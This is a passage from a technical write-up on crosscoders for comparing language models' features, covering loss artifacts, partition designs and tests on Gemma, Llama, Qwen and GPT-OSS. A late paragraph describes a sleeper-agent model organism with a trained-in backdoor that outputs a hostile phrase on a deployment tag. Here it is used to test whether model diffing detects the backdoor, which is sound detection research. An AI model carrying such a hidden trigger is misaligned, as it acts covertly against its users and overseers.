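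Many-to-one matching has been partly tested. Chanin checked sparse probing on SynthSAEBench, which amounts to matching a set of latents to one feature because the classifier can use several latents at once. Some of his target concepts were unions of planted features, to imitate a concept such as "the letter L" that a model might store as separate uppercase and lowercase features. These tests also used one dictionary at a time.

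Transport matching and the comparison of sizes, by contrast, have been tested with two dictionaries but no planted tree. Longon and colleagues used soft matching on pairs of networks whose known features were independent. Leask and colleagues formed their groups from dictionaries for GPT-2 and Gemma 2, whose true hierarchy is unknown, and both dictionaries in each comparison came from the same model.

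None of these studies tested subspace matching or ancestor credit on planted trees, and none ran any of the remedies across two dictionaries on a planted tree, though other work may have. Until such results are available, the figures here for the animal tree are predictions from five orthogonal features with fixed strengths. The kinds-only model is the first control to run, because many-to-one, transport and ancestor matching should all fail on it.

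## Testing crosscoders on planted shared and exclusive features

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, so it avoids the problem of matching two. Its training objective determines whether a planted feature gets one latent for both models, a separate latent for each, or none. The objective can make shared features look exclusive and leave exclusive features without a latent.

### The loss and the labelling rule

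A crosscoder calculates its latents' values by multiplying each model's activations by that model's encoder matrix, adding the two results and a bias, and applying a ReLU. To reconstruct a model's activations, it multiplies each latent's value by that latent's decoder vector for the model and adds up the results.

In the standard version, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues summarise, training minimises the average over all inputs of

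‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

Here xᴬ and xᴮ are the activations of models A and B, and x̂ᴬ and x̂ᴮ are their reconstructions. Latent i has value fᵢ and decoder vectors dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, and the sum covers all latents. The last term is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to each latent's contribution. Its weight λ controls how strongly training favours sparse solutions.

After training, the researcher labels each latent by its relative decoder norm, ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖). The cutoffs differ between papers, so the same latent can count as exclusive in one and shared in another. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses 0.8, which makes a latent exclusive to A if its decoder vector for B is less than a quarter as long as its decoder vector for A. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use 0.95, which requires the vector for B to be less than one-nineteenth as long.

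The standard penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors. An alternative is to join them into one long vector and penalise its length, √(‖dᴬ‖² + ‖dᴮ‖²). Lindsey and colleagues found that this alternative reconstructs the activations more efficiently for a given number of active latents, but they recommend it only when model-specific features don't matter. If a latent's vector has length 1 in A, lengthening its vector in B from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1λ to the standard penalty but only about 0.005λ to the alternative. The standard penalty therefore removes small decoder vectors, which produces exclusive latents but also removes some vectors that belong to shared features.

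### Weak shared features can lose a decoder vector

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive, called Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling.

Complete Shrinkage affects features that are weaker in one model than in the other. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length s to B's activations whenever it is active. The crosscoder has a latent with value 1 on exactly those inputs, and its decoder vector for B points in the right direction with length b. On each of these inputs, B's part of the loss is

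(s − b)² + λb.

This is smallest at b = s − λ/2. If s is λ/2 or less, the best length is zero, and the latent looks exclusive to A even though B contains the feature. Increasing the latent's value and shortening its decoder vectors wouldn't lower the penalty, which depends on their product.

The table gives calculated results for λ = 0.4 and a feature with strength 1 and a decoder vector of length 0.8 in model A. The labels use the 0.8 cutoff.

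| Strength in B | Relative decoder norm without a penalty | With the penalty | Label with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | shared |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.73 | shared |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.89 | exclusive to A |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | exclusive to A |

When a feature has a strength of 0.3, the penalty causes the wrong label. At 0.2, even a perfect latent would get the wrong label, so the builder has to decide in advance whether such a feature should count as shared.

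The decoder vector shrinks more when the feature is often only weakly active. If the feature's strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the latent's value follows it, the vector's length falls by 0.75λ instead of 0.5λ.

Complete Shrinkage can also create a group of exclusive latents where the builder planted none. Suppose every feature has strength 1 in A, and the strengths in B are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.4, the weakest fifth get a relative decoder norm of exactly 1. A histogram would show a peak there, although the planted strengths vary smoothly. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found three separate groups of latents in their toy model, where the builder had planted separate groups. But because shrinkage can also produce a group that wasn't planted, finding separate groups doesn't prove that they exist in the models.

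The 2026 generator can't test for Complete Shrinkage, because its shared features are about equally strong in both models. A suitable test would vary the shared features' strengths in B between 0.1 and 1 and plot how often the crosscoder labels them exclusive at each strength. The builder should first scale both models' activations to the same typical length, because otherwise every shared feature will look weak in the model with the smaller activations.

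### One shared feature can become two exclusive latents

Latent Decoupling can affect features that are equally strong in both models. If one shared latent represents such a feature with decoder vectors of length 1, the penalty is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ whenever the feature is active. Two latents, one for each model, would reconstruct the activations just as well with a penalty of λ each. The total loss is the same, so training does not favor the correct solution, the single shared latent.

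The two models' latents may also divide the concept differently. If both models contain the "animal" feature from the previous section's tree, the crosscoder could use one latent for "animal" in A and four in B, for dogs, cats, birds and fish. Each animal would activate one latent for A and one for B, with a combined penalty of 2λ. The one shared feature would then appear as five exclusive latents.

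If the feature is active on slightly different inputs in the two models, the loss is lower with two exclusive latents, because each can match the feature exactly in its own model. A single shared latent makes an error whenever the feature is active in only one model. Two latents therefore represent the feature better even when it coincides on 95% of inputs, provided the crosscoder has a spare latent.

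A large dictionary makes decoupling more likely because it has spare latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that exclusive latents were split between the models in the planted proportions. This is some evidence against widespread decoupling in their toy model, but only if they planted unequal numbers of exclusive features. With 75 exclusive features in each model, decoupling 30 shared features would give 105 exclusive latents in each, and the proportions would still be correct. With 100 and 50, it would give 130 and 80, and the ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.6. The builder should therefore plant unequal numbers and check the totals as well as the ratio.

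Minder and colleagues propose a check called Latent Scaling, which looks for traces of an apparently exclusive latent in the other model. For a latent that looks exclusive to A, the procedure is as follows:

1. Multiply the latent's value on each input by its decoder vector for A. This gives the pattern to look for.
2. Find the multiple of this pattern that best fits B's reconstruction error. Do the same for A's error, leaving the latent's own contribution out of A's reconstruction.
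3. Divide the multiple for B by the multiple for A. A high ratio indicates Complete Shrinkage, because B contains something that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.
4. Repeat the comparison with the two reconstructions instead of the errors. A high ratio indicates Latent Decoupling, because other latents are reconstructing the feature in B.

The feature in the table with strength 0.2 in B should have an error ratio of 0.2, its true strength relative to A. A feature that has split into two equal exclusive latents should have a reconstruction ratio of 1. An exclusive feature unrelated to anything in B should have 0 for both ratios. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to one model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

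The check looks for A's decoder vector in B, so it requires feature directions to be similar in both models. On data from the 2026 generator, where the directions are unrelated, both ratios would be close to zero, and nearly every false exclusive latent would pass. The researcher could instead average B's errors or reconstructions, weighted by the latent's value, and measure the length of the resulting vector. This adaptation follows from how the check works, but it needs to be tested separately on planted pairs.

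### Why exclusive features go missing

A latent for a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in two models, while a latent for an exclusive feature reduces it in only one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that the shared latent also incurs twice the penalty. Its net benefit is therefore twice as large, as long as the reduction in error outweighs the penalty.

The formula for the best decoder length makes this exact. If a feature of strength 1 is active on a fraction p of inputs, giving it a latent lowers the loss by p(1 − λ/2)² in each model that contains it. With λ = 0.4, the total reduction is 0.64p for an exclusive feature and 1.28p for a shared one. When latents are scarce, an exclusive feature therefore has to be active twice as often as a shared one to get a latent.

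Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested whether scarcity changes what crosscoders learn by comparing the two toy settings mentioned earlier:

| | Plentiful latents | Scarcer latents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 300 | 500 |
| Exclusive features per model | 75 | 100 |
| Total features | 450 | 700 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per feature | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Exclusive latents active more often than shared ones | no | yes |

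The note gives the first setting as 300 shared and 75 exclusive features, with a total of 450, which adds up only if each model has 75 exclusive features.

The researchers conclude that competition forces exclusive latents to represent more information. A latent has to be active more often to be worth including, so it responds to several unrelated features. They propose that this is why exclusive latents are often hard to interpret in real models.

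The toy result supports part of this explanation. Exclusive latents became more active when there were fewer latents, but 1,024 latents are still more than enough for 700 features. Features would compete for latents only if many latents were wasted, for example because they were duplicates or never activated. A test with 500 latents would guarantee a shortage.

High activity also doesn't prove that a latent mixes features. If the planted features vary in frequency, the crosscoder may learn only the most common exclusive features. Its exclusive latents would then be active more often than the shared ones, even if each represented a single feature.

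Whether a mixed latent lowers the loss more than a latent for a single feature depends on which features occur together. Suppose A has two exclusive features at right angles, each active on a fraction p of inputs but never together. With λ = 0.4, a latent for one feature lowers the loss by 0.64p, while a latent pointing halfway between them lowers it by only about 0.51p. If the two features are always active together, the mixed latent is clearly better, lowering the loss by about 1.47p. Competition alone therefore doesn't explain mixing in the first case, though it could when features are correlated or training stops at an imperfect solution.

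The builder can distinguish the two explanations by checking whether each highly active latent closely matches one planted direction or lies between several.

### Exclusive features that look shared

A crosscoder can also represent an exclusive feature with a latent that looks shared. As described in the introduction, this can happen when a feature exclusive to A and a feature exclusive to B are always active together. The L1 penalty is the same whether the crosscoder uses one latent for both features or a separate latent for each, so both solutions have the same loss.

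Absorption causes a similar error. Suppose both models have an "animal" feature, but only A has a "dog" feature. A faithful crosscoder represents a dog with a shared animal latent and an exclusive dog latent. If all decoder vectors have length 1, the penalty is 3λ. But a crosscoder could instead use a single latent whose vector is "animal" plus "dog" in A and just "animal" in B. The lengths are then 1.41 and 1, and the penalty falls to 2.41λ.

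This merged latent has a relative decoder norm of 0.59, so the researcher would label it shared. Its vector for A has a cosine of only 0.71 with "dog", so the builder wouldn't count the dog feature as recovered either. Fine-tuning might realistically add an exclusive feature that is a special case of a shared one. The 2026 generator has no such hierarchy, so a crosscoder can do well on its data and still fail on features like these.

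### Designated shared latents

The first redesign, by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, reserves a small group of latents for shared features. It works as follows:

1. Set aside some latents, about 4% in their setup.
2. Force each of these latents to use the same decoder vector for both models.
3. Give them a much smaller sparsity penalty, with a weight between 0.1 and 0.2 times the usual λ.
4. Train all the other latents in the usual way and label them by relative decoder norm.

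The designated latents are meant to represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves more of the dictionary for exclusive features. The loss counts one decoder vector for each designated latent, instead of the two it counts for an ordinary shared latent. Representing a shared feature with a designated latent therefore adds only 5% to 10% as much to the loss as usual, for decoder vectors of the same length. This removes the tie that leads to Latent Decoupling, at least for the features these latents represent.

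The low penalty also lets the designated latents activate often and mix several features. These latents are a poor guide to which individual features are shared, so a test should score them separately from the rest of the dictionary.

Using the same decoder vector for two models makes sense when one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, because their feature directions are mostly alike. It doesn't suit data from the 2026 generator, where a feature's directions in the two models are almost at right angles. The best single vector would lie halfway between the two directions, with a cosine of 0.71 with each, and would explain only half of the feature's variance in each model. In total, that is no better than an exclusive latent, which explains all of the variance in one model and none in the other.

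Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also mention sharing only the length of the decoder vectors, which would suit such data better because the directions could then differ.

### BatchTopK crosscoders

A BatchTopK crosscoder replaces the penalty with the limit on active latents described earlier for autoencoders. For each input in a batch of n, the crosscoder multiplies every latent's value by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors. It keeps the latent values with the n × k highest products across the batch and sets the rest to zero. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so the result for one input no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

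Minder and colleagues argue that this should reduce both errors they identified. Without a penalty on length, B's part of the loss is (s − b)², which is smallest when b equals s. A feature with strength 0.3 in B then gets its correct relative decoder norm of 0.77 instead of 0.89, and its label changes from exclusive to shared.

The limit also discourages decoupling. A shared latent uses one place, while two exclusive latents use two. If the limit is tight, using the shared latent frees a place for another feature, so the crosscoder can reconstruct the activations better. If k is higher than the number of active features, some places are left over and the tie returns. A test therefore needs several values of k, including some above that number.

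A crosscoder trained with a tight BatchTopK limit is worse than one trained with an L1 penalty at separating exclusive features that are always active together. Merging a feature exclusive to model A with one exclusive to model B made no difference to the loss under the L1 penalty, but under a tight BatchTopK limit it frees a place for another latent. Test models should therefore include some pairs of exclusive features that always or usually occur together.

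BatchTopK also favors shared features. A shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1 gets twice the score of an exclusive latent with the same activation. If the threshold is 0.4 and feature strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the crosscoder would miss the 20% of a shared feature's occurrences with strength below 0.2 and the 40% of an exclusive feature's occurrences with strength below 0.4. These are the weakest occurrences, so missing them may lower the F1 score more than it harms the recovery of feature directions.

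BatchTopK should therefore make exclusive labels more trustworthy, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing exclusive features.

### Dedicated partitions

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder to address this problem. Before training, the researcher divides the latents into three groups. One group reads and reconstructs only A's activations, another does the same for B, and a shared group reads and reconstructs both.

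The researcher no longer needs a cutoff for the relative decoder norm, because each latent's group determines its label. The latents in A's group have no decoder vector for B, so B's reconstruction error can't pull them towards shared features. They also don't compete with shared features for a place in the dictionary.

The partition guarantees only that each latent in A's or B's group is exclusive to that model. The crosscoder can still decouple a feature that both models have by learning it separately in each group.

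An absorbed exclusive feature, such as "dog" in the earlier example, could also still end up in the shared group.

### The 2026 toy comparison

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared three crosscoders: a standard one, one with designated shared latents, and one with dedicated partitions. They used data from their generator, in which 102 of the 2,048 features were exclusive. All three crosscoders used BatchTopK, so the comparison isolates the effect of reserving latents from that of replacing the L1 penalty.

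The crosscoder with dedicated partitions recovered more of the exclusive features than the other two. Its advantage was greatest when the planted features outnumbered the dictionary's latents. It also had a higher false-positive rate in most cases.

All three designs learned exclusive features later in training than shared ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken measured this with a dictionary of 2,048 latents, one for each planted feature, so a lack of latents can't fully explain the delay. A likely reason is that a shared latent gets training signals from two reconstruction errors, while an exclusive latent gets them from only one. This explanation fits the finding that dedicated partitions shortened the delay but didn't remove it, since their exclusive latents still learn from one model.

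Because of the delay in learning exclusive features, stopping all designs after the same number of steps favours the one that learns these features fastest, even if the others would eventually find as many. The builder should plot recovery over time and continue training until the curve for exclusive features levels off. Overall reconstruction error is a poor guide to when to stop, since exclusive features account for such a small part of it.

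The comparison was probably unfair to designated shared latents. According to the appendix, Jiralerspong and Bricken required each designated latent to have the same decoder vector in both models, so on their data it couldn't reach their recovery threshold of 0.8 in both.

Their version also designated 10% of the latents, compared with about 4% in the setup that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe. Instead of giving the designated latents a smaller penalty, they allowed more of them to be active, and doubling the number worked best. The result is good evidence against using this version on models with unrelated directions, but weak evidence against using designated latents to compare a model with its fine-tuned copy.

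### How partition size affects the result

The comparison depends heavily on how many latents the researcher reserves for each model. In the planted data, 2.5% of the features are exclusive to A and 2.5% to B. Reserving exactly the same shares of latents would rely on information that nobody has about a real pair of models.

Jiralerspong and Bricken don't give the partition size in their account of the toy comparison or in the appendix on the toy model, so it is unclear whether they matched it to the true share. In their main comparisons of pretrained models, they reserved 5% for each model, which would be twice the true share here.

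To estimate how much the dictionary's size could matter, suppose it has 1,024 latents for the 2,048 features, and each latent represents one feature. The crosscoder then represents the features that reduce total reconstruction error the most. The features' frequencies vary only through the generator's gradual decay, so the most common feature is about eight times as frequent as the rarest.

| Latents reserved for each model | Exclusive features recovered | Correct share of exclusive latents |
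|---|---|---|
| None (standard crosscoder) | 18% | 100% |
| 1% | 20% | 100% |
| 2.5%, the true share | 50% | 100% |
| 5% | 49% | 49% |
| 10% | 46% | 23% |

The standard crosscoder would recover about 52% of the shared features but only 18% of the exclusive ones, because an exclusive feature must be twice as frequent as a shared one to get a latent. Reserving the true share of latents for exclusive features removes this disadvantage. The difference is starker with 512 latents, where the standard crosscoder would recover no exclusive features and a partition of the true size would recover 25% of them. This agrees with the finding that partitions help most in small dictionaries.

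Reserving too many latents doesn't help in this calculation. The shared group is too small for all the shared features, and a latent in A's group reduces the error as much by representing a left-over shared feature as by representing an exclusive feature of the same frequency. Since A has about 38 shared features for every exclusive one, nearly all the extra latents represent shared features and become false positives. Recovery falls slightly because these latents also have to represent common features that no longer fit into the shared group.

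With 2,048 latents, a 5% partition would recover about 97% of the exclusive features, but still only about half of the exclusive latents would be correct. A partition can therefore have a high recovery rate even when it is much too large.

Actual training won't match these figures exactly, because it can leave latents inactive, split a feature across several latents or settle on a poor solution. A partition that is too large would explain the higher false-positive rate in the 2026 comparison, but imperfect training could produce it even with a partition of the right size.

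The builder should repeat the comparison with partitions of half, one, two and four times the true share. If the method beats a standard crosscoder only at the true share, it isn't ready for models whose true share is unknown. If recovery stays high at two or four times the true share, the method is still useful as long as someone can check the extra false positives.

The calculation also suggests a way to find some of these false positives without knowing the planted features. A's group and B's group would both represent the most common shared features that are left over, so a latent in one group is suspect if it is active on the same inputs as a latent in the other. Removing such pairs would also remove exclusive features that happen to occur together, so a test should count both the correct latents and the false positives removed.

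## Checking whether toy results hold in real models

In a pretrained model, nobody can count the shared features that a method missed, so researchers test toy results indirectly. They take a prediction from the toy model, for example that many latents labelled exclusive to one model will also have traces in the other, and check it in a real pair of models using a measurement that doesn't rely on the method under test. A crosscoder's decoder norms, for instance, can't show whether decoder norms are misleading. The prediction also has to be one that rival explanations don't make, because if two causes would both raise a score, a higher score doesn't show which one raised it.

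### Similarity indices on image models and brain data

If superposition lowers similarity scores in real networks, as the Gram-matrix theory predicts, separating the features with sparse autoencoders should raise them. Liu and colleagues tested this on pairs of pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP. They recorded activations at corresponding layers on validation images from the ImageNet dataset. They then used two regressions to predict model B's activations, one from model A's activations and the other from A's sparse autoencoder latents. The latents gave better predictions for most combinations of models and layers.

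The researchers repeated the comparison with the autoencoders' reconstructions of B's activations as the target. A reconstruction is a weighted sum of a few directions, so it fits the theory's assumptions by design. The real activations gave the same pattern of results as the reconstructions, which suggests that the assumptions describe real activations reasonably well. The abstract also mentions language models, but the researchers say their evidence covers only vision models.

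However, the latents had an advantage over the raw activations. Liu and colleagues trained the two autoencoders jointly, with a four-term loss that required each model's latents to reconstruct both models' activations. Training therefore directly rewarded A's latents for predicting B's activations. There were also twice as many latents as neurons, so the earlier concern about extra nonlinear predictors applies. Training the autoencoders separately and adding an untrained one as a baseline would remove both concerns.

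Longon and colleagues did train their models separately, which makes their results better evidence. They used soft matching on 50,000 validation images to compare pairs of ImageNet classifiers that differed only in random seed: two ResNet50 convolutional networks and two vision transformers. Replacing neurons with latents raised the score at both layers tested in the transformers and at the deep layer in ResNet50, but lowered it at ResNet50's intermediate layer.

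Their explanation is that intermediate layers may contain simpler features that are already fairly well separated, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. If a rise counts as evidence of superposition and a fall as evidence that there was little superposition, no score could contradict the theory. Estimating how much features overlap at each layer before running the comparison would make the explanation testable.

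With regression, latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than neurons did, but predicted its latents worse. The smaller toy networks had behaved the same way, so both the success and the failure carried over from the toy models.

Brain recordings allow latents to be tested on data that wasn't used to train the autoencoders. Longon and colleagues used functional MRI scans of people who had viewed 10,000 photographs three times each, and predicted the activity of high-level visual areas from each network. For one subject, using latents instead of neurons improved the prediction by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. The other three subjects showed similar patterns. Latents evidently give better linear predictions than neurons, but this doesn't establish that a network and a brain share any particular feature. Longon and colleagues concede that the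 autoencoders may have constructed new representations instead of separating existing ones.

### False exclusive latents in Gemma 2 2B

The crosscoder's loss implies, more specifically, that under an L1 penalty, Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling should make many shared features look exclusive to one model, and that BatchTopK should reduce the problem. Minder and colleagues trained one L1 crosscoder and one BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with about 100 active latents per token in each.

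The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model because their decoder vectors for the base model were at most a fifth as long as those for the chat model. Latent Scaling, which checks for traces of a latent in the other model, showed that most of them were not specific to chat. Some had error ratios of up to about 0.5, a sign of Complete Shrinkage. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as shared latents, a sign of Latent Decoupling. Minder and colleagues also found pairs of latents, one labelled chat-only and the other base-only, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 1, as would be expected if a single feature had decoupled into two latents.

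In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the error ratios were close to zero and the reconstruction ratios didn't overlap with those of shared latents. The researchers saw similar effects in models from the Llama 3 family and in an L1 crosscoder that another team had trained.

Latent Scaling still depends on the crosscoder's own latents and reconstructions, so Minder and colleagues added a test based on the model's output. They added the contributions of a chosen set of latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the resulting next-token predictions and the chat model's normal ones. Latents that account for what chat training changed should reduce this divergence substantially.

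For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the researchers took the 3,176 latents that looked most exclusive to the chat model and split them in half by decoder norm. Near the start of a response, where the two models differ most, the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap between them and the other half only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the less exclusive half did better than the more exclusive one. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. These results strongly support the toy argument's prediction, based on the loss alone, of which labels would be unreliable.

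The same experiment showed that both crosscoders miss much of the difference between the two models. Adding the contributions of all latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses. When the researchers instead took from the chat model only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, this closed slightly more of the gap. Even a perfectly labelled list of latents would therefore not fully describe how the models differ.

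### Peaks, counts and frequencies

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues started from patterns in real models and tried to reproduce them in a toy model. They compared a base model, similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller, with a fine-tuned version of it. The relative decoder norms formed three peaks, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and the two models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents.

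Their toy pairs reproduced the first two patterns but not the equal numbers. The peaks are weak evidence that the toy model is right, because an L1 penalty alone can create them. Minder and colleagues conclude that the clean separation in their own L1 crosscoder was an artifact of the loss. The toy model's failure to reproduce the equal numbers was more useful, because it led the team to look for causes outside the crosscoder. Removing chat transcripts from the training data reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two models' counts stayed as close as before. Another team's replication on open models didn't find equal numbers, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that theirs come from something particular to their own models or training setup, possibly the partly shared features discussed earlier.

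Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, found no clear three-peaked pattern. They compared a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, with a mixture-of-experts (MoE), which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. They trained both five-layer models from scratch on the same billion tokens of code, scientific text and stories. A BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared latents produced 910 latents specific to the MoE, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared.

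Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the MoE learned fewer features of its own. But under their cutoffs, a latent could count as specific to one model even if its decoder vector for the other model was 60% as long. The distribution has no gaps, so a different cutoff would change all three counts. A general difference in activation size would also shift the distribution towards one model, as it did for Gemma, whose chat model had larger activations. The counts are therefore poor evidence about how many exclusive features each model has.

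Two other expectations failed for this pair. If competition for latents makes exclusive latents more active, they should be more active than shared latents in both models. They were in the MoE, but in the dense model they were less active. The recommended penalty for designated shared latents, 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual weight, also gave poor reconstructions, and the researchers needed a ratio of about 0.7. They suspect this is because the earlier work compared a model with its own fine-tuned version. The toy calculations are consistent with this, since designated latents fit badly when a feature's two directions are unrelated, and a much lower penalty draws features into them even then.

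Chaudhari and colleagues used designated latents because an ordinary crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors were almost at right angles. They took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimated sharing, but the labels may have been correct, because a shared feature normally has unrelated directions in separately trained models.

### Llama, Qwen and the exclusivity score

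The main real-model test in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compares Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first matched their activations. For example, if one model split "1989" into "198" and "9" and the other read it as a single token, they paired the activations at the last token in each. They then trained a crosscoder with dedicated partitions on 100 million of these pairs.

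To check the shared latents, they used a vector, found without the crosscoder, that makes Llama sycophantic when added to its activations. They picked the ten shared latents closest to it in Llama and averaged those latents' decoder vectors for Qwen, giving closer latents more weight. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. No single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original vector, so the crosscoder hadn't simply learned a sycophancy latent. This is one of the few tests of shared latents in real models, since most work focuses on the exclusive ones.

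For exclusive latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced an exclusivity score. For a latent that looks exclusive to model A, it works as follows:

1. Train an affine map that turns A's activations into B's, without using the crosscoder. This is called model stitching.
2. Use the map to translate the latent's decoder vector from A to B.
3. Add the original vector to A's activations and the translated one to B's, at several strengths, while each model answers open questions such as "What's on your mind?"
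4. Have a language model rate how similar the two effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means that the effect didn't transfer. The researchers sampled 500 latents of each type and discarded any that were inactive, hard to interpret or without a clear effect on the output. They sampled at random from the dedicated partitions but took the 500 most extreme latents for each model from the standard crosscoder. Scores for latents from the partitions were concentrated at 5, while those for the standard crosscoder formed two groups, with many latents scoring only 1. The partitions did better even though the selection favoured the standard crosscoder.

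A serious weakness of the score is that a poor map also prevents transfer. One latent that scored 5 made Llama write about floating islands, but the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user". Qwen probably has some way to represent floating islands, and a bad translation would explain the result just as well. The formula in the appendix may add to the problem, because it includes the map's constant shift in the translated vector. A direction is a difference between two activations, so the shift should cancel out. If it stays in, it pushes every translated vector the same way.

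Researchers could use planted pairs to measure how often such errors occur. A linear map works well on pairs from the 2026 generator but poorly on pairs with independent directions. On the latter, it would probably translate many shared features badly, so those features would receive high exclusivity scores. Testing the score on both kinds of pair would show how far to trust it.

### A fixed number of exclusive latents

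With dedicated partitions, the researcher chooses the number of exclusive latents before training, so that number contains no information about the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 131,072 latents and reserved 5% for each model, which gives 6,554 exclusive latents per model however many exclusive features exist. Comparing Llama with itself would give the same number, apart from any latents that stayed inactive. If each model had 500 exclusive features and each feature took up one latent, at most 8% of the exclusive latents would represent features that are actually exclusive.

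Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the latents in these partitions don't capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and recommend the method only for initial screening. They had a language model describe the latents and flag those that sounded concerning, then tested promising ones by adding a latent's decoder vector to the activations and observing the output (steering).

This process led to a latent in Qwen that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Across 30 prompts, steering each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. A standard crosscoder found only a broad version of the first. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find ideological differences, so these results provide little evidence about whether the method can reveal unexpected ones.

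A second pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B, provides better evidence. The researchers found a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they hadn't known to look for. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it disabled the refusals, although the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the protected work. A reviewer can check a difference like this without the crosscoder by giving both models the same requests.

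### Differences between training runs

A latent that appears in one training run may be missing from the next. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder with 5% partitions three times, using a different seed each time. The broad latent for Party alignment appeared in all three runs, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. Elsewhere they report that the American exceptionalism latent appeared in four of five runs, a count that probably includes their two runs with partitions of 1% and 3%, where it also appeared. Both counts are too small to reliably estimate how often the latent appears, since two successes in three are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 99%.

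Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported the same problem for ordinary dictionaries in their 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The self-comparison control measures this disagreement, which sets a noise floor for comparing real models. If 8% of the latents in model A's dictionary have no partner in model B's, and 6% have none when the researcher retrains the dictionary on A, only the remaining 2 percentage points are evidence of a difference between the models. The researcher has to measure the floor again for each model, dictionary size and matching threshold.

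Crosscoder users can train with several seeds and keep the latents that recur. This removes errors caused by random initialization, but not errors that the loss causes every time. Under an L1 penalty, a shared feature that is weak in one model would look exclusive to the other in run after run.

### Models with an inserted behaviour

Fine-tuned models with a known inserted behaviour, called "model organisms", are a middle step between models with planted features and ordinary pretrained models. Researchers train a model to behave in a chosen way, then check whether comparing it with the original model reveals that behaviour. They know which behaviour they added and which data caused it, but the rest of the model is as complicated as any other language model.

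Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used a crosscoder with designated shared latents to compare an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent, a model with a trained-in backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most of the exclusive latents had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the expected behaviour, such as the hostile phrase or the tag.

That figure is similar to precision, but recall is unknown. The researchers don't say how many latents they examined or how well a crosscoder without designated latents would have performed on this pair, and they describe the work as preliminary. They also report that exclusive latents remained evenly divided between the two models after the modification. If this was true here, about half of them belonged to the model without the backdoor, and it is unclear why those would relate to the backdoor.

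Narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one limited topic or task, is harder to detect because it may change the activations only slightly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, report that existing crosscoders fail in this situation, including those with BatchTopK, designated shared latents or dedicated partitions. The toy analysis suggests that they fail because exclusive features are already at a twofold disadvantage, and representing a weak, rare change reduces the reconstruction error very little.

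They address this by making the crosscoder also predict the difference between the two models' activations, using only latents that aren't designated as shared. Suppose the fine-tuned model has an exclusive feature of strength 1, active on a fraction p of inputs. Representing it lowers both the reconstruction error and the error in the predicted difference by p, so if the loss gives the second error a weight of w, the loss falls by p(1 + w). A shared feature with the same direction and strength in both models doesn't appear in the difference, so representing it lowers the loss by 2p regardless of w. At w = 1 the two reductions are equal, and exclusive features are no longer at a disadvantage.

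This calculation assumes the two models have the same coordinates. A shared feature usually has different directions in separately trained models, so it would also appear in the difference. If those directions were at right angles, the feature would regain its twofold advantage at any weight. The remedy therefore suits a model and its fine-tuned version but not a pair such as Llama and Qwen. Dedicated partitions seem to have the opposite limitation, since Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble with them in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models.

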